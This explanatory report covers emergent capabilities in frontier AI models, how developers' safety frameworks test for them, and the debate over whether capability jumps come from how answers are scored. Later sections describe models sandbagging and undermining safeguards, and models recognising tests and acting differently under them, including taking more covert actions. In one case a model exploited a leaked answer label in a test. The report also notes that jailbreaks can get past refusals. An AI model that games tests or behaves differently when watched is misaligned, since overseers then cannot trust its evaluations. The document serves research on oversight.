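# Emergent capabilities in frontier AI models and how developers' safety frameworks handle them

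## What safety frameworks do and why unplanned capabilities are hard for them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Each can translate, write programs and answer scientific questions, though nobody built a separate component for each task. Developers sometimes discover that a new model has an emergent capability, which in the broad sense means an ability they neither aimed for nor predicted. Researchers also use the term more narrowly, for an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

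Many of these surprises are welcome, but some bear on weapons, computer security or people's control over the models. The leading developers have written safety frameworks to address these. The frameworks are policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when they appear. This approach depends on foresight, because a company has to identify a capability before it can write a rule about it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists the unpredictable arrival of new capabilities among the technical obstacles to managing AI risk.

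### Where a model's abilities come from

A language model acquires its abilities through training, whereas a programmer decides line by line what ordinary software will do. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical structure containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, most of them called weights. During pre-training, the first and most computation-heavy stage, they feed the network an enormous collection of text and have it predict each next word. An algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. After weeks or months, the network has learned a good deal of grammar, chemistry and programming, because all of these help it predict the next word.

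In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on selected examples, reward answers that people prefer, and reward solutions that a computer can check, such as a program that runs correctly. They choose what to train for, but their targets are broad. A company may want a model that is better at writing code but not at breaking into other people's systems, yet training for the first skill can also improve the second. Bengio and colleagues observe that systems able to write working programs also help people create malware. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early proposal from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes a similar point about biology, that an ability to help with bioweapons would probably arrive alongside abilities useful in medical research.

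Developers find out what a model can do by testing it. The training objective is a poor guide to the finished model, because predicting the next word only partly matches the developers' goal of accurate and helpful answers. Inspecting the weights is also inadequate, because a network spreads information across so many of them that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

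A company can add tools, a memory or a web browser to a model after training, or let it compute for longer before it answers, and any of these changes may bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on how safety frameworks work, recommends giving skilled testers the time and resources to get the best performance they can out of a model, which is known as elicitation. It also says that probably nobody will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

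### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, whether or not it tends to do it. The tendency is called a propensity. For example, a model may be able to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, but decline when a user asks for one. It has the capability but, in that setting, lacks the propensity. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and these refusals are one kind of safeguard, a measure that lowers the risk from a capability. Other safeguards include monitoring, limits on who may use a model, and security around its weights.

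Refusals are a weak safeguard. Users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, and anyone who obtains the weights can undo the refusal training altogether. This is a good reason to set thresholds mainly by what a model can do rather than by how reliably it refuses.

Propensity matters more where the danger comes from the model's own conduct. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines both sandbagging and undermining safeguards as an "ability and propensity". A model sandbags when its performance on a test differs so much from its performance in real conditions that the test is misleading. It can undermine safeguards by, for example, deceiving the people or systems that oversee it. Such tendencies are hard to measure because they can vary with the situation. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more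 common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so good behavior in tests may not carry over to real use.

### The if-then commitment

The central promise in most frameworks is that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay deployment or further development until specified safeguards are in place.

In the Carnegie primer's example, the "if" is a tripwire, which a model crosses when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. More precisely, the primer suggests someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a chance of success above 10 percent. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly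 unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

Most frameworks use the term "capability threshold" for a described level of ability at which the risk of severe harm rises meaningfully. Nobody can test conclusively whether a model has reached such a level for weapons, because volunteers would have to build and release a real one. Developers instead use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology or laboratory tasks with a harmless organism. A model that fails these is unlikely to manage the harder task. Success is harder to interpret, since a model may pass and still be some way short of the threshold. Some developers therefore leave a buffer and act when tests suggest that the threshold is near.

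OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability can therefore be both surprising and harmful and still fall outside its framework. For example, a model that proved unexpectedly good at defrauding pensioners could ruin many lives without coming near that threshold. OpenAI writes that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve, and that its wider safety work covers lesser harms.

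One reason to write the rule in advance is political. People who expect dangerous capabilities within a year and people who think they will never appear can accept the same conditional promise, because it requires little beyond testing if the condition is never met. The practical reason seems stronger. Good security for model weights can take a long time to build, while a capability may appear quickly, so a company needs to know beforehand what it must have ready.

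In its 2023 proposal, METR wanted a policy to set thresholds with matching protections and also to explain how the developer would catch early warning signs, whether it was prepared to pause if protections fell behind, and how outsiders could verify that it had kept its commitments. Much of what outsiders can verify comes from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

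### From voluntary policy to law

METR, then called ARC Evals, worked on the idea of safety frameworks with several parties in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's central promise to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever their capabilities exceed its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

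At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies by December 2025, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced a second version to replace the trial version of its framework, promising a sharper focus and stronger requirements for safeguards.

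Developers also began to act on their conditional promises. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed, and added safeguards as a precaution. This is some evidence that the method can work when a framework lists the capability and the company takes an ambiguous result seriously. It is weaker evidence of how well the added safeguards performed, and Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on real-world effectiveness as limited.

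In October 2023, after some readers worried that its proposal might be taken as a substitute for regulation, METR revised the text to say that it expects voluntary commitments will not be enough to contain the risks. Since 2025, lawmakers have begun to make parts of the practice mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union has a code of practice that helps companies comply with its AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to both frontier safety laws and METR's original proposal. The California law, as quoted by METR, requires a description of the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which leaves developers a large part in choosing them.

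In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after a model named Astra had come close to the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. (Hugging Face hosts AI models and data.) On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold, the first of its models to do so. The framework's strictest rules therefore came into play while OpenAI was rewriting it.

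### What a list of capabilities leaves out

OpenAI at least had a rule that applied to Astra, because it had listed cybersecurity as a danger since 2023. If a listed kind of ability appears early or is stronger than expected, the if-then rule still applies, provided that someone runs the right test. An ability that nobody thought to list has no threshold, and there is probably no test designed to find it or safeguard designed to contain it.

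In 2023, under the heading "Unknown unknowns", OpenAI acknowledged that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It committed to following new research, watching for misuse and continuing to consider whether to add categories. It also planned a fast-track process for emergencies. These steps are sensible, but nothing in that passage restricts the release of a model while OpenAI works out whether an unfamiliar ability needs a new category.

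Companies make different judgments about which capabilities to list in their frameworks. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk in 2023 but left it out of the three areas it tracked in 2025. According to METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, and the chipmaker NVIDIA's covers persuasion. A model that turned out to be far more persuasive than its developer expected could therefore trigger a prepared process at one company and cross no threshold at another.

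Developers may not need to foresee every dangerous capability to protect against it. The Carnegie primer argues that many different threats call for the same protections, and that strong security for model weights would probably help against dangers no one has yet imagined. This argument is persuasive for theft but weaker for refusals and monitoring, which developers have to design for particular risks. A filter built to catch questions about pathogens, for example, offers little protection against the misuse of an unrelated skill.

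A framework can also list capabilities that may contribute to severe harm but not the actions the developer must take in response. When the Carnegie primer appeared in September 2024, Google DeepMind had described dangerous capability levels but had not yet fixed which safeguards each level required, leaving the company to decide case by case.

Developers have good reasons to leave the response open. The science is young, and the Carnegie primer warns that the evaluations and safeguards people favor today could look ill-conceived after another year or two. A company that commits to a detailed response before it understands a capability may spend its effort on the wrong protection. But a company that postpones the decision may have to make it with a finished model and competitors close behind. Bengio and colleagues point out that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers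 to less cautious rivals.

Anyone judging these frameworks faces three questions. What counts as an emergent capability, given that an apparent surprise may come from how researchers measure a model? How do developers find such capabilities, classify them and report them to the public and regulators? Is it enough to name a capability as a concern without requiring a particular response? The third answer depends partly on the first two, because a promise to decide later is worth more from a company that notices the capability early and tells others what it has found.

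## When a capability counts as emergent

People use "emergent" in at least four ways. They may mean that a capability is absent from small models and present in large ones, or that the developer never trained the model for it. They may mean that nobody forecast it, at least at the level it reached. Or they may mean that it went unnoticed until someone found it after release or learned a better way to draw it out.

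An ability can fit all four descriptions, but many fit only one or two, and each description needs different evidence. To show that an ability depends on scale, researchers need a series of models of different sizes. To show that it was not a training target, they need to know how the developer trained the model, which outsiders rarely know. To show that nobody forecast it, they need a reliable record of forecasts.

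GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, shows that a capability can fit one description of emergence and not another. Its largest version could add three-digit numbers, while its small versions almost never could. Two years later, other researchers reported that a GPT-3 model could also reason through a problem step by step, without first seeing worked examples, if they worded the prompt differently. Both abilities depended on scale. Anyone who gave the model sums in 2020 could see the arithmetic, but the step-by-step reasoning was discovered only when people found the right prompt.

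### Abilities that appear with scale

Developers can predict a model's loss very well before they train it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic described how loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The curve is regular enough for a company to calculate what a given improvement will cost. Ganguli and colleagues thought this predictability was one reason companies were building large models so quickly.

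Particular abilities were much harder to predict. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time. The model with 13 billion parameters was right 8 percent of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80 percent of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, since one day's weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any single task makes up a tiny part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes slowly.

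Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) set out the usual scale-based definition of emergence in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They adapted the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" and collected dozens of cases. In a typical case, scores stay near chance as models grow, then climb steeply past a certain size. They wrote that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extending the trend from the smaller models.

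One of their cases also shows that experts can misjudge why a model's scores fail to improve with size. On Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence, GPT-3 scored no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's later PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture, scored well above chance.

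Emergence also depends on factors other than size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while two older models, with 137 and 175 billion, did not. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. The size at which an ability appears therefore applies only to one family of models trained in one way, and it can shrink as methods improve. A safety rule that applied only above a fixed number of parameters would soon be out of date.

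### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a test gives credit only when every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of *L* tokens right with probability of about *pᴸ*. For a ten-token answer, the arithmetic is as follows.

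| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the exact-match score rises from 0.11 to 0.60. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right. It would probably score zero on a 100-question test, which a researcher could easily mistake for complete inability.

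This argument is compatible with the smooth fall in loss. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability *p* it gives to the correct token, so *p* equals exp(−loss). If loss falls smoothly as models grow, *p* rises smoothly, and so does the chance of a perfect answer. For long answers, however, that chance stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but their approximate curves still look much like the published ones.

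"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of by exact match, performance improved smoothly with model size. With exact-match scoring and more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

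They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that was the source of many reported cases. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92 percent of the abilities listed earlier as emergent. These were exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives a model 1 if it assigns the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports, by choosing a strict enough score.

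Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual progress look sudden. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because jumps also occur in classification tasks, where a model only has to choose an option. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading is also all-or-nothing. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, a continuous measure of the error in a model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They added that they had explained some reported cases but had not shown that emergent abilities cannot exist.

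### Jumps that survive a change of score

The Brier score later proved less decisive than it had seemed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tracked their scores on 12 tests as the loss fell. On eight tests, scores rose from the start. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and math word problems in both languages, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all began to improve on these four tests at about the same loss.

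Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of examination questions with continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the right option still began to rise only at the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a 25 percent probability. A model can improve its Brier score by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning any right ones. This weakens the evidence from LaMDA, because a smooth improvement in the score need not reflect a smooth gain in knowledge.

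Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. Under their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This works well when a thoroughly trained small model outperforms a poorly trained large one, but loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Their loss threshold of 2.2 therefore applies only to their own training mixture, and a company cannot take a warning level from someone else's experiment. They also caution that further turning points may not exist at larger scales.

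*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes, which appeared together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews the later literature, choosing the metric carefully removes some but not all of the irregularity. Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the original examples, and Du and colleagues seem to be right about some of the rest.

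The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but grows steadily under a finer one. Someone studying how networks learn might reasonably say no, but for someone trying to prevent harm, the answer depends on which score more closely reflects the harm.

### When harm depends on finishing the task

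Many serious harms require a person or a model to complete a series of steps. Epoch AI, a research organization, makes this point about cyberattacks in an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. An attacker has to both find a weakness and develop an exploit that uses it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic was most concerned in its internal tests by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine those blocks into a complete attack.

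The table above also applies to an attack that takes ten steps and fails if any step fails, with steps in place of tokens. If a model's reliability at each step rises from 80 to 95 percent, a moderate and perhaps predictable gain, its chance of completing the attack rises from about one in ten to about six in ten. The all-or-nothing score describes the danger better here, because an attack that stops at the ninth step may do little damage. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) likewise observe in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure policymakers care about most may be inherently discontinuous.

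This calculation simplifies real attacks. An attacker who can easily retry does not need a high success rate. At 11 percent per attempt, 20 independent attempts give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A skilled person can also take over at the step where the model fails. In both cases, the model becomes dangerous before it does well on the full task. Conversely, a single step that neither the model nor its user can manage will block the attack, however good the model is at the other steps.

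A developer that measures each step of a task separately can see progress while the score for the whole task is still near zero, and can set its warning level based on that early progress. To do this, it has to know what the steps are, and it has to build safeguards before the model completes the task reliably. If each new model is much stronger than the last, even a smooth trend may leave little time between the warning and the danger.

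### How far ahead developers can forecast an ability

Forecasting works best once models have begun to succeed at a task. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on programming problems from models trained with about a thousandth of the computing power. Performance is much harder to forecast on a task where every existing model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend.

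Snell and colleagues tackled this problem by fine-tuning models, or training them further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than ordinary ones, when they were still weaker, and more examples raised that loss further. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to only a handful of examples to estimate when an ordinary model would start to succeed.

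The researchers used saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to succeed on four tests. The method could predict this for models trained with roughly four times the computing power on math word problems and general examination questions, and roughly twice the computing power on tests of common sense and grammar. For a harder programming test that Meta's Llama 2 models almost always failed, they predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger model in the series to test this prediction.

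The result is encouraging, but a fourfold lead is too short if a developer's next model uses ten times as much computing power. The method also needs training examples for the task, so somebody must already have thought of the ability and collected examples of it.

Differences in conditions explain the apparent contradictions among results from 2025. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, fluctuated, jumped or showed no trend. The pattern could also change between research groups. On one test of common sense, scores rose steadily in one group's models but varied erratically in another's.

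Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple predicted accuracy much more successfully in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They related accuracy *Q*, adjusted for guessing, to training compute *C* with a simple formula, −log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α, where *A* and α are constants fitted for each test. For models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used to fit it, the formula was off by about 2 percentage points on average across 12 tests. The largest error was 5.6 points, on math word problems.

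Krajewski and colleagues worked under favorable conditions, however. They kept the ratio of data to model size constant and fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, which excludes the period before an ability has appeared. Their results are good evidence that developers can forecast growth in a known ability, but leave open when a new one will appear.

Work from 2026 has extended the successes but has not closed this gap. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits smooth curves to accuracy on several popular tests within one family of models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper range of scores that many different models reach after post-training, when they are closer to what the public will use. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes extrapolating task performance as a challenge, even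 with carefully built metrics.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is the most direct attempt to predict an ability before it appears. It made successful forecasts for individual training runs of small models, but describes the method as unproven for frontier models. The forecasts relied on a known early sign inside the network, and researchers know of no such sign for most dangerous abilities. Frontier developers also typically have only one run of each large model, so they cannot compare it with runs in which the ability did not develop. A change in the training method can also shift the timing enough to make the forecast wrong.

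The general level of the best models is easier to predict. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale and found that the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A company can reasonably use this trend to plan for a stronger model next year, but would learn little from it about whether that model will be able to break into a computer network.

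### Claude Mythos Preview and skills outside the training target

Claude Mythos Preview's skill in computer security is a clear recent example of a dangerous capability that its developer says it did not aim for. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, which they describe as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting security flaws.

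Anthropic's previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In another test, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control over what the program does next, on ten separate targets.

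Epoch AI, an outside evaluator, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also judged Mythos Preview a major advance in developing exploits. The UK government's AI Security Institute called it a step up over earlier models in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. The institute reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, whereas Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks.

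Anthropic's statement about training means only that nobody set out to teach the model these security skills. It does not rule out training on security-related text or on programming tasks that call for much the same skills, and outsiders cannot inspect the training to see how much of either it included. Anthropic presumably did train for the general abilities behind the skills, such as writing code and working independently. Whether a capability is "untargeted" is therefore a matter of degree, and usually only the developer can judge it.

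Developers can also expect a skill they did not target. Anthropic was already regularly testing its models' ability to find and exploit flaws, and a month earlier it had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing them than at exploiting them. If anything surprised the company, it was how far and how fast the ability grew. In the model's system card, Anthropic writes of a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks, but that phrase describes the size of the change, not what the company had predicted.

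The comparison also provides little evidence about emergence with scale. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview may differ in data and training methods as well as in size, and the older model succeeded twice, so it already had some ability.

### A working definition

The broad sense of "emergent" is the most useful for judging safety frameworks. In this sense, a capability is emergent if the developer neither aimed for it nor forecast it. A forecast should mean a prediction, recorded before the tests, of roughly what level the model would reach. Otherwise any developer could say afterward that it had expected some progress. Anthropic says it did not aim for Mythos Preview's exploit skills. If so, whether they count as emergent depends on what the company predicted internally.

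Under this definition, an ability that depends on scale is not necessarily emergent, because the developer may have predicted it. A developer may fail to predict an ability because it improves suddenly, or because nobody tried to forecast it. An ability discovered after release is not necessarily emergent either. Testers may have missed it although the model already had it at release, and the developer may even have predicted it.

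The frameworks' central rules use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A model crosses a threshold whether the ability grew gradually or suddenly, and whether or not the developer intended it. The rules therefore cover all four senses of emergence for any listed capability, provided that the developer's tests detect it.

Some passages address particular senses of "emergent" more directly. OpenAI's 2023 section on "unknown unknowns" concerns dangers the company had not foreseen. OpenAI's 2025 definition of sandbagging covers one way an ability can go unnoticed. METR's 2023 proposal on early warning signs applies to abilities that grow quickly between tests.

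## How developers test for capabilities they did not plan

Developers test for dangers they have already described, and they find many unplanned capabilities this way. But an unfamiliar kind of ability may go unnoticed until a tester, a user or an outside researcher comes across it.

### Choosing what to test

OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It uses this account to set a capability threshold, then looks for tests that can serve as proxies for that threshold. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat.

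OpenAI suspects that one of the main obstacles for such people is laboratory skill, especially the knowledge that scientists pick up at the bench and rarely write down. Its four High-level biology tests therefore focus on fixing failed experiments. If the real obstacle is something else, such as obtaining materials, high scores on these tests would overstate the danger.

OpenAI commits to testing every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI staff will use the agent. It also commits to testing minor updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is the closest the testing rules come to addressing emergent capabilities directly, but it is somewhat circular, because someone has to notice the increase before the rule requires the tests that would measure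 it.

### Drawing out what a model can do

The next step is elicitation, in which OpenAI tries to approximate what a capable attacker could get from the model. It uses the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions) and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If the company plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model, since an attacker could do the same.

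Elicitation can fail for mundane reasons. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that allowed five tokens per answer. The service running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16, so it returned an error message for each of the 2,189 questions. The scoring program searched the error messages for the letters A to D, found a few, and reported an accuracy of 0.3 percent. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4 percent.

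Even when everything works, OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed with different testers, better tools or more time. After release, many more people will try, with better scaffolds as techniques improve, even if the model never changes. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on certain tasks the elicitation method affected results much more than the model version did.

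Developers have no obvious point at which to stop testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance. It suggests matching the effort that a motivated attacker would make, which is sensible but requires the developer to guess how hard an attacker would try.

### Automated tests, then experts

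OpenAI tests models with "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives." Scalable evaluations are automated, so OpenAI can repeat them for every model. Each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance to indicate that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Deep dives are slower and more expensive. They can include attempts by experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies with volunteers, and assessments by outside organizations.

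The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that makes recommendations to the company's management. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It considers all the evidence and does not have to follow the scores. But if no automated test crosses its indicative threshold, the group may recommend no further action. A poor automated test can therefore do the most damage by missing a capability, because the experts may then never look more closely.

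### The biology results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that interpreting the scores takes judgment. Astra is trained to refuse some biology questions, and a refusal would normally count as a wrong answer. OpenAI therefore also calculated each score with refusals counted as successes, which gives a cautious upper estimate for that test.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Refusals counted as successes |
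|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

With or without the adjustment, Astra passed the threshold on the virology test and TroubleshootingBench and missed it on published protocols. Whether it passed the tacit-knowledge test depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Its two scores on that test correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, so the adjustment gave Astra credit for 16 questions it had refused or not fully answered. It would have needed to get 10 of those right to reach 80 percent.

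SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks and also tested Astra, leaves refusals out of the calculation instead. On the tacit-knowledge test, that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, still above the threshold. Both methods involve guesswork, because refused questions may be harder than answered ones. Testing a version that does not refuse would be more direct. OpenAI's framework calls for such a version, and the company used one for its more advanced biology tests, but for these four tests it adjusted the scores of a model that refuses.

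Three of the four adjusted scores were above their thresholds, so OpenAI classified Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It added that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people might change this conclusion. This approach seems reasonable, since beating most experts on a written test does not prove that a novice could use the model's advice in a laboratory.

OpenAI also ran four tests for its Critical level, at which a model could help an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen. Astra did not cross the threshold on any of them. In a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, for example, its best score was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60.

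### Weak thresholds and worn-out tests

OpenAI set three of the High-level thresholds at about the 80th percentile of human experts' scores. The scores came from 36 experts for the virology test, 19 for the test on published protocols and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile depends on a few people's scores, so a different 12 experts could have produced a noticeably different threshold.

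The Critical thresholds are even less certain. For three of the tests, OpenAI relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and said that setting a threshold was difficult. The experts could say what score would worry them, but they could not check their answers against an example of a model that had the dangerous ability.

Tests can also become saturated, meaning that so many models score near the top that the test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI thinks this may have happened to the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, two of the three tests on which Astra crossed the threshold, and is considering retiring both. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with its narrow cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest ones, which take a person up to 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how much further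 the models' abilities extended.

A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a low threshold, but not that it is nearing a higher one. A replacement test can show this, but its scores can't be compared directly with those from the old test. A sudden gain is then harder to recognize, unless the developer also runs the new test on its older models.

A test can overstate a model's capabilities if the model saw the test material, or something close to it, during training. This is called contamination. OpenAI suspects it inflated Astra's perfect score on a test of turning known browser flaws into exploits. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

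A test can also reveal clues to its answers. In one biology test, OpenAI asked models to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without telling them that only one would. Some preliminary versions of the model worked out that there was only one from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI found the leak by reading records of the models' work, and the leak contributed to its decision to retire the test.

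### Models that recognize a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognize a test. Each model read 746 transcripts and was asked whether each one came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models ranked them correctly 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors.

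Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show what models can recognize when prompted, and models may notice less unprompted. The results also depended on which model had produced the real-use transcripts. Still, evaluators cannot assume that a frontier model will mistake a test for real use.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated, without prompting, in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it observed were not substantial evidence about how well-behaved Astra was.

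Experiments suggest that models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that a model took more covert actions when OpenAI and Apollo suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning. Counting explicit mentions of testing may miss some of this effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what a model has learned about evaluations can make it behave more safely even when it never mentions being tested.

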